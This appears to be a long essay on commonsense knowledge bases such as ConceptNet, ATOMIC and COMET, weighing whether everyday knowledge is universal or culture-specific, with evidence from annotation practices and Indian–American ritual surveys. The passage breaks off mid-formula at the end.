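# Is commonsense universal? Culture and commonsense knowledge bases for language systems

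## What commonsense knowledge bases contain and how they are made

A commonsense knowledge base is a machine-readable collection of everyday knowledge, such as that lemons are sour, that a net is for catching fish, and that people who get a compliment usually feel flattered. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built these collections since the 1980s so that programs that handle language can use facts that speakers and writers leave out. The two best known are ConceptNet, a network of facts linking words and phrases, and ATOMIC, a collection of expectations about how people act and feel. Both consist of short statements, usually with no record of where or for whom they are true. Some researchers think this is right, because everyday knowledge is what everybody shares. Others object that the collections present the habits of some people, mostly Western ones, as facts about people in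 general. A third group doubts that sorting the facts by country would solve the problem.

### Why programs needed to know the obvious

*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019), a survey of the field, begins with a story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Jack needs money, so he shakes his piggy bank, and he is disappointed when it makes no sound. Any reader understands that Jack found no coins, though the story never mentions that piggy banks hold coins, that coins are metal or that metal rattles. Understanding a pronoun can also require unstated knowledge. In "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big", grammar alone cannot settle what "it" refers to. The reader has to know that a container must be larger than its contents. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

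A program cannot easily learn such facts by reading, because people assume everyone knows them and so leave them out of what they write. In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) gave this as the reason for collecting them deliberately. They pointed out that a program without commonsense might recognise "I had an awful day" as negative from the word "awful", but fail to understand "I got fired today". They also quoted Minsky's guess that commonsense amounts to knowing perhaps 30 or 60 million things, which made the job look enormous.

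Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge that people expect others to have and so rarely state. Knowledge bases store it as assertions, typically triples made of a first phrase, a relation and a second phrase, such as (dog, HasA, tail). Storks and colleagues separate commonsense from "common knowledge", meaning well-known facts that people do spell out, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. They accept that common knowledge varies by region and culture, but expect commonsense to be roughly the same for all humans. Liu and Singh are less consistent, defining commonsense first as knowledge that all people possess and, in the next sentence, as knowledge that most people possess. Much of the later argument is about the difference between these two definitions.

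General commonsense is knowledge that nearly all people supposedly share, such as Liu and Singh's example, "A lemon is sour". Cultural commonsense is what one group takes for granted and another may not. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, illustrate it with a wedding invitation. Most people in the United States would expect to spend a few hours at the wedding with around a hundred guests, while many people in India would set aside several days and expect several hundred to more than a thousand guests.

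Commonsense consists mostly of defaults, which describe the typical case and tolerate exceptions. Losing a job usually makes people unhappy, for example, but Liu and Singh observe that some people are happy to lose a job they dislike. Because a counterexample does not refute a default, anyone checking a knowledge base will find it hard to tell whether a rule holds everywhere with exceptions or only in some places.

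*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines culture as the values, norms and practices that members of a community share and learn, and that guide how they interpret things and act. This definition is workable, but it leaves open what counts as a community, and scholars disagree about much else in the concept. Acharya and colleagues reviewed the older literature on cultural groups and concluded that culture is hard to define, even before anyone tries to list the knowledge that goes with it. Their survey asked participants about birthplace, language and religion, but grouped them only by nationality, which served as a cultural proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture. They said they would want to use a broader set of factors in future.

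### ConceptNet: facts from volunteers and dictionaries

The earliest large project, Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, relied on specialists who wrote facts by hand in a formal logical language. By 2003 it held about 1.6 million facts. Push Singh, at the MIT Media Lab, wanted a faster way. His key premise in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) was that every ordinary person already has the common sense that machines lack. Anyone with a web browser could therefore contribute.

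In 2000 Singh launched Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers typed facts in plain English. Some completed templates such as "A hammer is for ____" or "People want ____". Others read a two-line story (Bob had a cold; Bob went to the doctor) and added what they thought a reader would need to know, for example that people with colds sneeze or that the doctor might have worn a white coat. The site asked for sentences that even a child could understand, and contributors supplied ones such as "Chairs are for sitting on" and "You often find a hairdryer in a bathroom". Singh counted about 400,000 items from some 8,000 users by 2002, and by 2004 the site had 700,000 sentences from 14,000 contributors.

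ConceptNet began as a network built from those sentences. Extraction rules turned each usable sentence into one or more assertions. For example, a sentence about cycling accidents became EffectOf("fall off bicycle", "get hurt"). The 2004 version had 1.6 million assertions, twenty relations and about 300,000 concepts. About 1.25 million of the assertions were generic links recording only that two concepts were related, leaving around 350,000 with more definite content.

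Later versions took in much more than volunteers' sentences. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, list these sources:

- Open Mind Common Sense and sister projects in other languages (volunteers in Brazil and Mexico had separate collections of their own)
- the online dictionary Wiktionary, in several languages
- games designed so that players reveal everyday knowledge as they play
- WordNet, a database of word meanings, with its counterparts in other languages
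- a Japanese multilingual dictionary
- OpenCyc, the free part of Cyc
- a subset of DBPedia, which holds facts from Wikipedia's information boxes

ConceptNet had over 21 million assertions and over 8 million terms, linked by 36 core relations. It had at least 10,000 terms in each of 83 languages. Its assertions include (dog, HasA, tail) and (net, UsedFor, catching fish). Each term carries a code for its language, but all languages share the same relations, so the Portuguese sentence "O alimento é usado para comer" (food is used for eating) is recorded with the same UsedFor relation as an English one. Other assertions connect words across languages, such as English "cold" with Czech "studený".

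That breadth comes mostly from a dictionary, Wiktionary, which accounts for 18.1 million of the assertions, more than four fifths. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) classed 90% of the 3.4 million English assertions in a later version as lexical or taxonomic, meaning that they link synonyms or related words, or state that one thing is a kind of another. The everyday part is much smaller and came largely from Open Mind and the games. The language codes identify only the language of the words, not the speakers' culture. Portuguese speakers in Lisbon and São Paulo, for example, may have quite different ideas about breakfast.

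### ATOMIC: expectations about events

ConceptNet is strongest on things and words. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) collects knowledge about events: why people do something, what has to happen first and what follows. Because text leaves out the obvious, Sap and colleagues paid people to write this knowledge down instead of extracting it from text.

They began by collecting 24,313 common event phrases, or base events, from stories, books, Wiktionary idioms and Google Ngrams, a table of how often word sequences occur in digitised books. Each event is a verb and the words that go with it. They replaced details with a blank when the combination was too rare, as in "drinks ____ in the morning". They also replaced people's names with the placeholders PersonX and PersonY. For events with more than one person, three workers decided which mentions referred to the same person, because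 "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" lead to very different expectations. They kept an event if at least two of the three workers accepted the same reading.

The next step was to ask questions about nine relations that link an event to its likely causes and consequences. In the relation names, "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for others. The table uses "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" as the example for seven relations and "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee" for the other two, xNeed and xEffect.

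| Relation | What the answer gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why PersonX does it | to be nice |
| xReact | how PersonX feels afterwards | good |
| oReact | how others feel | flattered |
| xWant | what PersonX wants to do next | chat with PersonY |
| oWant | what others want to do next | compliment PersonX back |
| oEffect | what happens to others | PersonY smiles |
| xAttr | how people would describe PersonX | flattering; caring |
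| xNeed | what PersonX has to do first | put the coffee in the filter |
| xEffect | what happens to PersonX | gets thanked |

The annotators (people paid or recruited to write or judge items in a dataset) came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each event and relation, up to three annotators wrote up to four answers each, in their own words. Sap and colleagues reasoned that fixed categories would have taken longer to learn and would probably have been too narrow for the range of things people know. For five of the relations, annotators first indicated whether the question applied, because PersonX doesn't intend some events and some affect nobody else.

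This produced 877,108 triples. More than half concern further events, and the rest describe mental states or PersonX's character. To check quality, other Mechanical Turk workers judged the answers for a random sample of events and found 86.2% of them valid, ranging from 78% for descriptions of PersonX to 95% for PersonX's feelings. Writers and judges came from the same marketplace, so the test measures how far such workers accept one another's expectations, not whether people elsewhere would accept them. For example, the stored prerequisite for calling the police is to dial 911, which is the emergency number in only some countries.

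### From stored assertions to models that write them

However large, a fixed list runs out: if nobody wrote an entry for an event, a program finds nothing. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, dealt with this by training a language model on the lists. They started from GPT, an early OpenAI model which had already learned to predict the next word from a large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. They then showed it triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. Given the first phrase and the relation, the model had to produce the second phrase: from "take a nap" and Causes, it should write "have energy". Training minimises

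L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs only over the words of the second phrase. In other words, the model loses points for each word of the stored answer to which it gave a low probability, taking into account everything before that word.

After training, COMET could complete assertions about events that were not in its training data. Human judges accepted 77.5% of its top answers for ATOMIC-style prompts and 91.7% for ConceptNet-style ones. The ATOMIC figure is not far below the 86.2% for answers that people wrote, but it fell to about 56% when Bosselut and colleagues took ten answers per prompt instead of one. A copy they trained without the pretraining scored 49.5% on the same ten-answer test. COMET's output therefore draws on both the annotators' answers and the text used to pretrain GPT.

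Hwang and colleagues called such systems "knowledge models" and built a larger resource to train them. They thought that no handmade collection would ever cover every situation, and that its main value would be in teaching a model to fill the gaps. Their ATOMIC 2020 has 23 relations and 1.33 million assertions, including 172,000 from ConceptNet. It adds the uses of objects (a popcorn bucket holds popcorn, but could also be a hat at a costume party) and things that hinder a plan, such as a cat allergy for someone who wants to adopt a cat. Workers accepted 91.3% of a sample, compared with 88.5% for the original ATOMIC and 41.7% for TransOMCS, a much bigger collection that software had extracted from web text. This standard is generous, though, because it includes assertions that a worker thought only sometimes true or likely. A custom confined to certain places can therefore be accepted without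 any note of where it applies.

A year later, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, used GPT-3, a far larger successor of GPT, instead of human annotators to write a knowledge base. They showed it ten sample events at a time, drawn from a pool of 100, and it produced 165,000 new ones. It then wrote ten answers for each event and each of seven relations. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples. These cost around $6,000, or a tenth of a cent each, compared with the researchers' estimate of about six cents for a human-written triple. A second model, a "critic" trained on human judgements, could discard bad triples, and the filtered collection was both larger and more accurate than ATOMIC 2020.

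West and colleagues also found their machine-made collection more diverse overall than the human-written one, but not for the relation that describes PersonX's feelings. For that relation, the machine-made collection has over a million triples but only about 2,000 distinct answers, while the human-written one has about 12,000 distinct answers in 62,000 triples. One might expect people to differ in their emotional reactions, but GPT-3 repeated a small set of them.

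The whole line of work kept the premise of Open Mind. In *GD-COMET*, Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) trace this work from ConceptNet and ATOMIC through COMET to the later versions, and object that COMET and its successors assume that commonsense is universal.

### What the collections are for in 2026

In 2020, it was still unclear whether language models would need commonsense knowledge bases. Hwang and colleagues doubted that making models bigger would give them commonsense, and found that a small model trained on ATOMIC 2020 beat GPT-3 by about 12 percentage points at completing assertions. But most language systems in 2026 get their commonsense from pretraining and don't consult a knowledge base. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which argues for a new explicit collection, concedes that large language models do very well on tasks requiring knowledge of the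 world. It objects that this knowledge stays implicit, so developers who need it in explicit form have to rebuild it for each project. People can at least read a written assertion, object to it and add a condition.

Measuring what commonsense knowledge the models have absorbed is difficult. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on four standard multiple-choice tests of commonsense and on eight tasks that call for unstated knowledge in context, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. Test scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks. The models came from older, freely downloadable families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the finding may not apply to the strongest current systems. It is still a reason not to treat one test score as a measure of a model's commonsense as a whole.

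Researchers still use the old collections as source material and as templates for new ones. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) describes ConceptNet and ATOMIC as a de facto standard for researchers building datasets, and itself starts from ATOMIC. *PCoKG* (2026), a project on personality-aware commonsense reasoning, lists several graphs modeled on ATOMIC, including one for Chinese conversation and one for emotions. Tonga and colleagues start from the view that pretrained models already hold much cultural knowledge implicitly. They had GPT-4o write ATOMIC-style assertions about daily life in five countries. Smaller models given these assertions got better at cultural reasoning and storytelling.

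## The case for one general store of commonsense

Hardly anyone who builds commonsense resources has written a full defence of leaving culture out. Their reasons are found in definitions, instructions to annotators and complaints about cost. Together, these reasons make a reasonable case for a general store, but a smaller one than those that exist.

### Commonsense as what everyone agrees on

*The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998) describes Cyc's subject matter as the knowledge that each person assumes everyone else already has. Its examples include that you should carry a glass of water with the open end up, and that every animal has a mother and a father. The second claim is false, since some animals reproduce without a mate. Lenat accepted that many such items are simplifications or misconceptions, but he thought this was irrelevant because what matters is "the universality of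 the agreement". A speaker can leave out whatever the listener is sure to supply, even if it is false.

If commonsense is what nearly everyone accepts, then a belief that only one society accepts falls outside the subject, just as organic chemistry does. It should be removed from a commonsense knowledge base rather than labeled as specific to that society. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020), a project to extract commonsense from a large public collection of facts, applies a similar rule. Its principle of "commonness" admits only knowledge about well-known concepts that most human beings share, so it includes the fact that houses have rooms but excludes the number of rooms at Versailles.

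*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a long survey of how to build knowledge bases, distinguishes more sharply between commonsense and cultural knowledge. It defines commonsense as what virtually all humans agree on, such as that mountains are steep and that children live with their parents. It classes greeting people with a handshake as "socio-cultural knowledge" because the custom is usual in the West but very uncommon in large parts of Asia. The survey recommends collecting both kinds. On this view, the wedding customs that Acharya and colleagues gathered are worth having, but they belong in a separate collection, so their absence from ConceptNet or ATOMIC is not a defect.

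Under this definition, whether something counts as commonsense depends on how many people know it, and the experts' own examples suggest that people guess badly at what everyone knows. Lenat's list of universal knowledge includes "the USA is a big country". His description of the background that practically everyone shares was for "modern America", and included famous books, films and advertisements. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, offered "London is in the south of England". Do, Li and colleagues (2024) quote that example in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, a survey of definitions. They found that, apart from a few foundational works, the papers they surveyed gave no defining feature of commonsense. Almost all of those papers referred back to Liu and Singh, so the definition has spread by citation, without a count of how many people know the things it covers.

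### Three claims about universality

Someone who defends a general store, or attacks one, may have any of these claims in mind:

- All commonsense is universal.
- Some commonsense is universal, so a common core exists.
- A knowledge base without cultural labels is a good approximation of that core.

Almost nobody believes that all commonsense is universal. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024), a survey of research on everyday reasoning about causes, lists universality among the marks of commonsense, but also notes that a thumbs-up means approval in one culture and is impolite in some others. Examples of local customs therefore don't refute the case for a general store. A common core almost certainly exists, but its existence doesn't show that ConceptNet or ATOMIC captures it. Whether an unlabelled knowledge base comes close to the core depends on what its builders put in and what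 they filtered out.

### Physical and psychological knowledge

The best evidence for a shared core of commonsense concerns physical objects. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, described commonsense as background knowledge "that all humans share". He divided it into a basic understanding of human motives, an understanding of how the physical world works, and the common facts that an average adult knows. For the first two he could draw on developmental psychology. Young children expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path and to move only when something touches it. Psychologists test this by showing babies events that break these rules and looking for signs of surprise. One online study that Gunning describes recruits babies of four to twelve months, who have had little time to pick up local customs.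 Early appearance is only indirect evidence that an expectation is universal, though, and a result from babies in a few countries would still need checking elsewhere.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning built by more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries, provides more direct evidence. For one part of it, two native English speakers wrote 109 questions about objects, space, time and counting, avoiding local dishes and customs as far as they could. Native speakers of 131 language varieties then corrected machine translations of the questions and checked that the right answers were still right. Only six questions were removed for every variety, because their wording was ambiguous in English or in translation, not because people disagreed about the facts. One of them involved the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same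 verb for both. Two more questions were removed only for Ekpeye, which has no words for north, south, east and west.

So a core of physical knowledge exists, and a builder can write it down once and translate it. *mCSQA* (2024), a set of commonsense questions in several languages, suggests the same for language models, which may be able to use what they learned in one language to answer a question in another if the question doesn't depend on a particular culture. The size of this core is unclear. The 103 questions that survived don't measure it, because the writers had picked them for being neutral. In another part of *Global PIQA*, contributors wrote their own questions, and 40.8% of some 29,000 counted as culturally specific. That figure doesn't measure the local share of everyday knowledge either, because the organisers had encouraged contributors to write about local things.

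The physical argument also covers less than builders need it to. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023), a study of commonsense in language models, has separate categories for physical commonsense (dropped objects fall to the ground) and social commonsense (it is polite to say "thank you" when making requests). The fact that objects fall everywhere is not evidence that the rule about thanking people is universal.

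Basic psychology lies somewhere between the two. Only part of the assertion "a gift pleases the receiver" is universal. People everywhere have wants and are usually pleased when somebody meets them, but applying this to gifts requires knowing which things make good presents and what accepting one commits you to. In Mandarin, for instance, "to give a clock" sounds like a phrase for attending a dying parent, so a clock can upset the person who gets it.

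### What "typically" can excuse

Defenders can also point out that commonsense assertions are defaults. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes commonsense conclusions as tentative and based on the best information available, and adds that it is often impossible to list every precondition of an action. So "a bride wears white" is a first guess rather than a claim about all brides, and a program should drop it on reading that the dress was red.

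How good this defence is depends on what "typically" means. One way to make it exact is to read "an A is typically B" as

P(B | A, G) > t,

where G is a population and t is some threshold, say one half. An assertion without a label leaves G open. That does no harm if the probability is about the same in every population. But suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of brides in one country wear white and 10% in another. The assertion is then true of the first country and false of the second. For the two together the probability could be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on how many brides each country contributes.

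"Dropped objects fall" easily qualifies as universal commonsense. It has exceptions, such as helium balloons, which rise when you let go of them, but the exceptions are the same in every country.

"People eat breakfast in the morning" does nearly as well, because breakfast more or less means the morning meal, though some people skip it and others fast. The hour and the food vary much more. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier project that asked people in Brazil, Mexico and the United States when they ate and what they had at each meal. The general assertion is safe because it leaves out those details, but this also makes it less useful, since it can't help a program judge whether ten o'clock is late for breakfast.

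In a claim about gifts, "typically" accounts for the unwanted jumper, since people everywhere sometimes dislike their presents, but not for the clock, which is unwelcome mainly among people who share a language and its associations.

The defence fails for a default such as "a bride wears white". Many Indian brides wear red, so the exceptions are concentrated in particular populations. A program also cannot rely on later information to correct the guess. A story about a wedding in Delhi may never mention the colour of the dress because its intended readers already know it, and a commonsense knowledge base is meant to supply what writers leave out. A program can use "Delhi" as a reason to drop "white" only if it already has some knowledge about weddings in India. Overriding the default therefore requires the cultural knowledge that the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. Cyc could let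 a specialised assertion override a general one, but somebody had to enter the specialised one first.

ATOMIC also holds several answers to each question, which keeps one habit from being presented as the only one. Sap and colleagues asked workers what PersonX "typically" needs to do before an event and would "likely" want to do after it, and treated the replies as a distribution over likely inferences. If PersonX drinks coffee, PersonX may have brewed it or bought it, and ATOMIC can include both answers. However, at most three workers answered each question. If a group makes up 5% of the workforce, three workers picked at random will include nobody from it about 86% of the time (0.95³). And when an unusual answer does get in, ATOMIC doesn't record whom it fits. ATOMIC predicts that someone making coffee for another person will add cream and sugar. Even if it also included "serves it black",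 a program couldn't tell which answer to choose for a given person.

### The price of a label

The practical objection to labels is that they are hard to assign well. Since 1989, Cyc's staff had been sorting assertions into contexts, which are named sets of assumptions within which a group of assertions holds. Lenat reported that picking the right context for every new item was "distracting and time-consuming". Careless choices led to wrong answers, and staff who ignored the system ended up with a few enormous contexts.

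He also showed how many conditions a label would have to cover. For the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", he listed more than twenty unstated assumptions, including that the person is not a baby and is not running a marathon, that the wind is weaker than a hurricane, and that the culture uses umbrellas against rain and not just against sun. Nobody could write all of these down for every rule. Leaving one out does little harm when everyone can supply it, and people anywhere know that babies don't carry umbrellas. But an outsider is likely to miss the assumption about culture, so a builder has more reason to write that one down.

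Labels also cost money, about six cents for each human-written triple by West and colleagues' estimate. At that price, ATOMIC's 877,108 triples would cost roughly $53,000, and collecting as many for each of fifty countries would cost about $2.6 million. If the $53,000 were split among the fifty countries instead, each would get around 17,500 triples, many of them repeating the common core. Finer divisions would cost even more. Nguyen and colleagues collected cultural commonsense for 386 groups, including countries, religions and occupations, and for five aspects of culture, which makes up to 1,930 combinations. They judged it very expensive to create training examples for all of them, so they used an existing language model to sort the knowledge.

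Another argument for a general store is that annotators may not agree on which assertions are culturally specific. *Global PIQA* describes cultural specificity as fairly subjective, and its organisers needed six guidelines for a single English-speaking annotator to apply. A worker in Ohio can report what brides wear there, but is badly placed to judge whether the same is true in Kerala. This is a good reason not to ask workers how widely an assertion holds, and an equally good reason not to treat their approval as evidence that it holds everywhere. Acharya and colleagues recorded workers' nationality, which takes one question per person instead of one per assertion. Cost is therefore a strong argument against labelling every item with its true scope, but a weak one against recording who supplied it.

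### How close the existing stores come to the core

Defining commonsense by universal agreement implies filtering out assertions that aren't universally accepted, but the checks that builders describe don't do this. Raters for *NovaCOMET* (2023), a later knowledge model, judged whether an assertion holds always or often, sometimes or likely, or never. They could also mark it as too unfamiliar to judge, or as true but outdated. They had no option for "true, but only in some places", and the form didn't specify the population in which an assertion was supposed to hold often.

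Nguyen and colleagues say that ConceptNet and ATOMIC concentrate on "universal" commonsense, meaning assertions that almost all people agree on. This overstates how universal ATOMIC is, since it records what seemed likely to workers on a single marketplace and includes the instruction to dial 911. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) states this kind of limit more openly. Its discussion specifies that "humans" means English-speaking workers on Mechanical Turk, and leaves to future research which items are shared almost unanimously and which only locally.

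Builders could still run the filter, deleting "a bride wears white" and keeping "people hold a ceremony when they marry". Even Acharya and colleagues, who object to assuming that commonsense is universal, organised their survey around six rituals they call "fairly universal": birth, coming of age, marriage, funerals, new year and birthdays. A general store of such outlines, with local details kept elsewhere, would fit the definition much better than present collections do. It would also be much smaller. Lenat thought that "precious little" belonged in Cyc's most general context, because everything in it had to carry over unchanged to all the others. His test was stricter than requiring all people to agree, since some of Cyc's contexts described works of fiction, but a store meant to hold for everyone needs a similar test.

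## The case that everyday knowledge depends on culture

Lenat counted something as commonsense if a speaker can leave it out and trust the listener to supply it, but how much a speaker can leave out depends on who is listening. In *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, Steffensen (1981) describes showing an Indian woman a letter about a friend's wedding, one clause at a time, and asking what would come next. When they reached the ceremony, the woman said that if she were the writer she wouldn't describe it, because her friend would already know about starting the fire, going round it seven times and tying the knot. She would mention only what was out of the ordinary. Most people in the world could not fill in those details, so the details fail the test of universal agreement, but between these two friends they work as commonsense does.

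Acharya and colleagues used knowledge of this kind to criticize most earlier work, which they said "views common sense as a universal monolith". They also wrote that nobody had explored the problem before, although Junia Anacleto and others had published a paper on common sense and cultural differences in 2006.

### The premises of the critique

The argument has four steps:

1. Many everyday events go differently in different groups.
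2. Members of each group find their own version obvious.
3. Commonsense resources record one version without saying whose it is.
4. Systems built on those resources will therefore misread people from other groups.

Some everyday events clearly vary by culture. *FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), a set of test questions about food customs, shows how closely general and local knowledge can mix. Anyone would sooner eat a salad with a fork than with a chainsaw, but whether to eat a bowl of rice with a fork or chopsticks depends on where you are. The study by Acharya and colleagues can't show how many everyday events vary in this way, because they chose events whose customs were likely to differ and two countries that they expected to contrast.

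The claim about obviousness matters most, because without it wedding customs would be ordinary information that people explain to one another. Robert Rueda, in a chapter on culture and reading research, describes cultural models as so familiar that the people who hold them often don't notice them. Steffensen and two colleagues tested something close to this in the 1970s. Adults from India and the United States read one letter about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding, and were asked to write down each letter from memory as exactly as they could. Both groups read the letter about their own kind of wedding faster and remembered more of it, but they also added details that fitted the custom and were not in the letter. They more often distorted the events in the other letter. In *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981) explain why both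 groups needed to read both letters. In earlier experiments everyone found the same text foreign, so that text might simply have been harder.

The claim about missing labels is true of ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Whether a reader misreads as a result depends partly on noticing that something is unfamiliar. Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 American eighth-graders a letter about boys trading insults in a school lunch queue. The writers meant the exchange as "sounding", a game of ritual insults played mainly by Black teenagers for an audience. White pupils were more likely than Black pupils to read it as a fight rather than verbal play, although many Black pupils also saw a fight.

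Steffensen compares the two experiments. Even a naive reader can see that a wedding letter describes a foreign custom, but the white pupils from the countryside had no such warning, because the other letter made sense to them as a story about a fight. The letter's phrase "the dozens were flying" uses another name for the game, but one pupil remembered it as fists flying by the dozens. A system that relies on an unlabelled default could likewise produce a coherent story that is wrong. All these pupils were American, so a label for nationality would not have helped.

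### A survey of six rituals

To collect the missing knowledge, Acharya and colleagues picked the United States and India because both countries use English and have many workers on Mechanical Turk. They needed events that people in both countries would recognise by a short name. A question about Passover would make little sense to a Hindu participant, for example, and "a sports game popular in your culture" would make different people think of different things, so they chose six widely shared rituals, from birth to funerals.

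The researchers adapted their questions from ATOMIC. Participants described the event, named the most important people in it, and answered eleven questions about each person: what the person intends and needs to do beforehand, uses during the event, and does and feels afterwards. None of ATOMIC's nine relations covers what a person uses during an event. The form replaced "PersonX" with whatever the participant had just entered, such as "bride", so each group could choose which people to answer questions about.

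A pilot collected 12 responses, two each from the United States and India for each of three rituals (coming of age, weddings and funerals). Mechanical Turk workers supplied another 65 (33 from the United States and 32 from India). The combined 77 responses included at least five for each ritual in each country.

As expected, American participants said that a wedding lasts a few hours, with a median of fewer than 100 guests, while Indian participants said that it lasts several days and has several hundred guests. For funerals, the Americans again answered a few hours, while the Indians answered 13 days and expected about twice as many people as the Americans did. Participants in both countries gave similar durations for the other four rituals and similar attendance for coming-of-age rituals.

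Participants also differed over what a bride has to do. Americans wrote about dresses and planning, while Indians wrote more about the rites and about the bride getting to know the groom's family and perhaps the groom. The next table lists the people each group ranked as most important, in order.

| Ritual | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | mother, father, doctor | father, mother, family |
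| Coming of age | self, parents, siblings | parents, family, relatives |
| Wedding | bride, groom, bride's mother | bride, groom, groom's mother |
| Funeral | spouse, pastor or priest, parents | father, son, family |
| New year | spouse, parents, friends | friends, spouse, family |
| Birthday | self, partner, family | parents, family, relatives |

Some of these differences may come from how people understood the question. The Indian list for birthdays, for example, leaves out the person whose birthday it is. Perhaps participants had a child's party in mind, or took "important people" to mean everyone else.

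### Merging the answers into one graph

Acharya and colleagues wanted to turn the answers into a knowledge graph like the existing ones. Each answer became a node, and the question that prompted it became the link from the event or person to that node. They merged answers with identical wording. In their sample graph for weddings, orange nodes come from Indian participants, green from American participants and purple from both. Thicker links show more frequent answers.

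This design has an advantage over separate collections of general and cultural commonsense because nobody has to decide in advance what is universal. Workers report what they themselves expect, and combining their answers shows the overlap. With two countries, a purple node shows only that both groups gave the answer. Many more groups would have to give it before anyone could call it general commonsense.

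Matching exact words exaggerates the difference between the groups, because "joy" and "happiness" would remain separate nodes. The colours can also hide a difference, because they belong to the nodes and not to the links. For example, Americans might say a bride needs to buy jewellery before the wedding, while Indians might say she receives it afterwards. If both groups write only "jewellery", the node turns purple even though their claims differ. Putting the country on each link would prevent this. Acharya and colleagues planned to process the answers further, for example by identifying which sense of a word a participant meant, but this alone would not show which group had made which claim.

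### How much the survey can support

Acharya and colleagues ran no statistical test because, they said, they had too few responses, and they presented their findings as qualitative. Even a sample this small could still show a clear difference in the durations. Weddings and funerals were both in the pilot, so each should have had about seven participants per country. If all seven Indians had given longer times than all seven Americans, the probability of such a clean split by chance would be about 0.0006 (2 in 3,432) under a standard rank test. The published medians don't show whether the answers separated that cleanly. The evidence for the order of important people is much weaker, since different answers from one or two participants could have reversed "mother, father".

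A larger problem is that the participants may not be representative. All of them were comfortable answering a long form in English, and most were Mechanical Turk workers with high approval ratings. Seventeen named Tamil as their native language and only seven named Hindi, although India has several times as many native speakers of Hindi as of Tamil. If the Tamil speakers were all in the Indian group, they made up nearly half of it. Since Acharya and colleagues grouped people only by nationality, the Indian participants' expectations would appear in the graph as India's. English-speaking online workers may also know more about American customs than most Indians do, so the survey could understate the differences.

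The paper's appendix raises the concern that such work could reinforce stereotypes, and leaves it for future research. The answers about brides show how this could happen. Some Indian brides hardly know the groom before the wedding, but a program that assumed this of every Indian bride would insult many of them. Labels can therefore introduce errors too. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether language models know how widely a norm applies, includes statements that present one country's norm as an obligation for everyone and statements that present a universal norm as specific to one country.

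### Does the funeral result show a difference in customs?

The 13-day answer is the most striking in the survey and the hardest to interpret. Hindu families usually cremate the body soon after death, often within a day, and many communities continue the rites until about the thirteenth day. The Indian participants were presumably counting this whole period, while the Americans were counting a service and a burial. The pilot called the event "death rites/funeral", which encourages people to count the whole period. So part of the difference may come from what people take the word "funeral" to cover.

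Asking two separate questions would settle the matter: how long the gathering to bury or cremate the body lasts, and how long after a death close relatives keep performing rites. I would guess that the gathering lasts a few hours in both countries and that the rites continue much longer in India.

 

If so, the word and the custom both differ. Most American families have no equivalent to the thirteen days of rites, under any name. A builder still needs to know which difference to record, because a program could otherwise conclude that an Indian cremation takes 13 days. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), a survey of customs within India, makes this distinction between words and customs explicit. When asked about games at harvest festivals, participants from the south named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a bull, while those from central India named a different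 activity, kite flying.

The wedding invitation avoids the problem. "How long do you expect to be gone?" has a definite answer whatever the word "wedding" covers.

### Facts about a group and default assumptions

Defenders of a general knowledge base can reasonably reply that culture adds facts to it but doesn't make commonsense itself vary. "Weddings in India often last several days" is as true for a reader in Ohio as for one in Chennai. Once a custom is labeled with its culture, it is an ordinary fact, like the name of a capital city.

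The reply is right about truth, but facts about groups are not enough to supply what people leave unsaid. A default assumption is what someone fills in when a detail isn't specified. A woman in Ohio may know that Indian weddings last for days and still picture a single afternoon when a colleague mentions "a wedding".

Steffensen saw readers rely on defaults when she went through the Indian letter with an Indian and an American woman. The Indian reader assumed that a marriage that "was arranged only a month ago" was a match made by the families, and when Steffensen finally asked about it, she replied, "I didn't even think of it any other way." The American saw that the phrase could also mean planning the event. Even after deciding that the wedding was Indian, she guessed that the bride wore an old-fashioned dress, because people do that in her own culture and she had no Indian default to use.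 These are only two readers, but they show that identifying a culture and reasoning from its assumptions are separate steps.

The difference can also be put as a formula. Let F be "the wedding lasts more than a day" and let G range over groups. Then, as a simplification,

P(F | message) = Σ P(F | wedding, G) × P(G | message),

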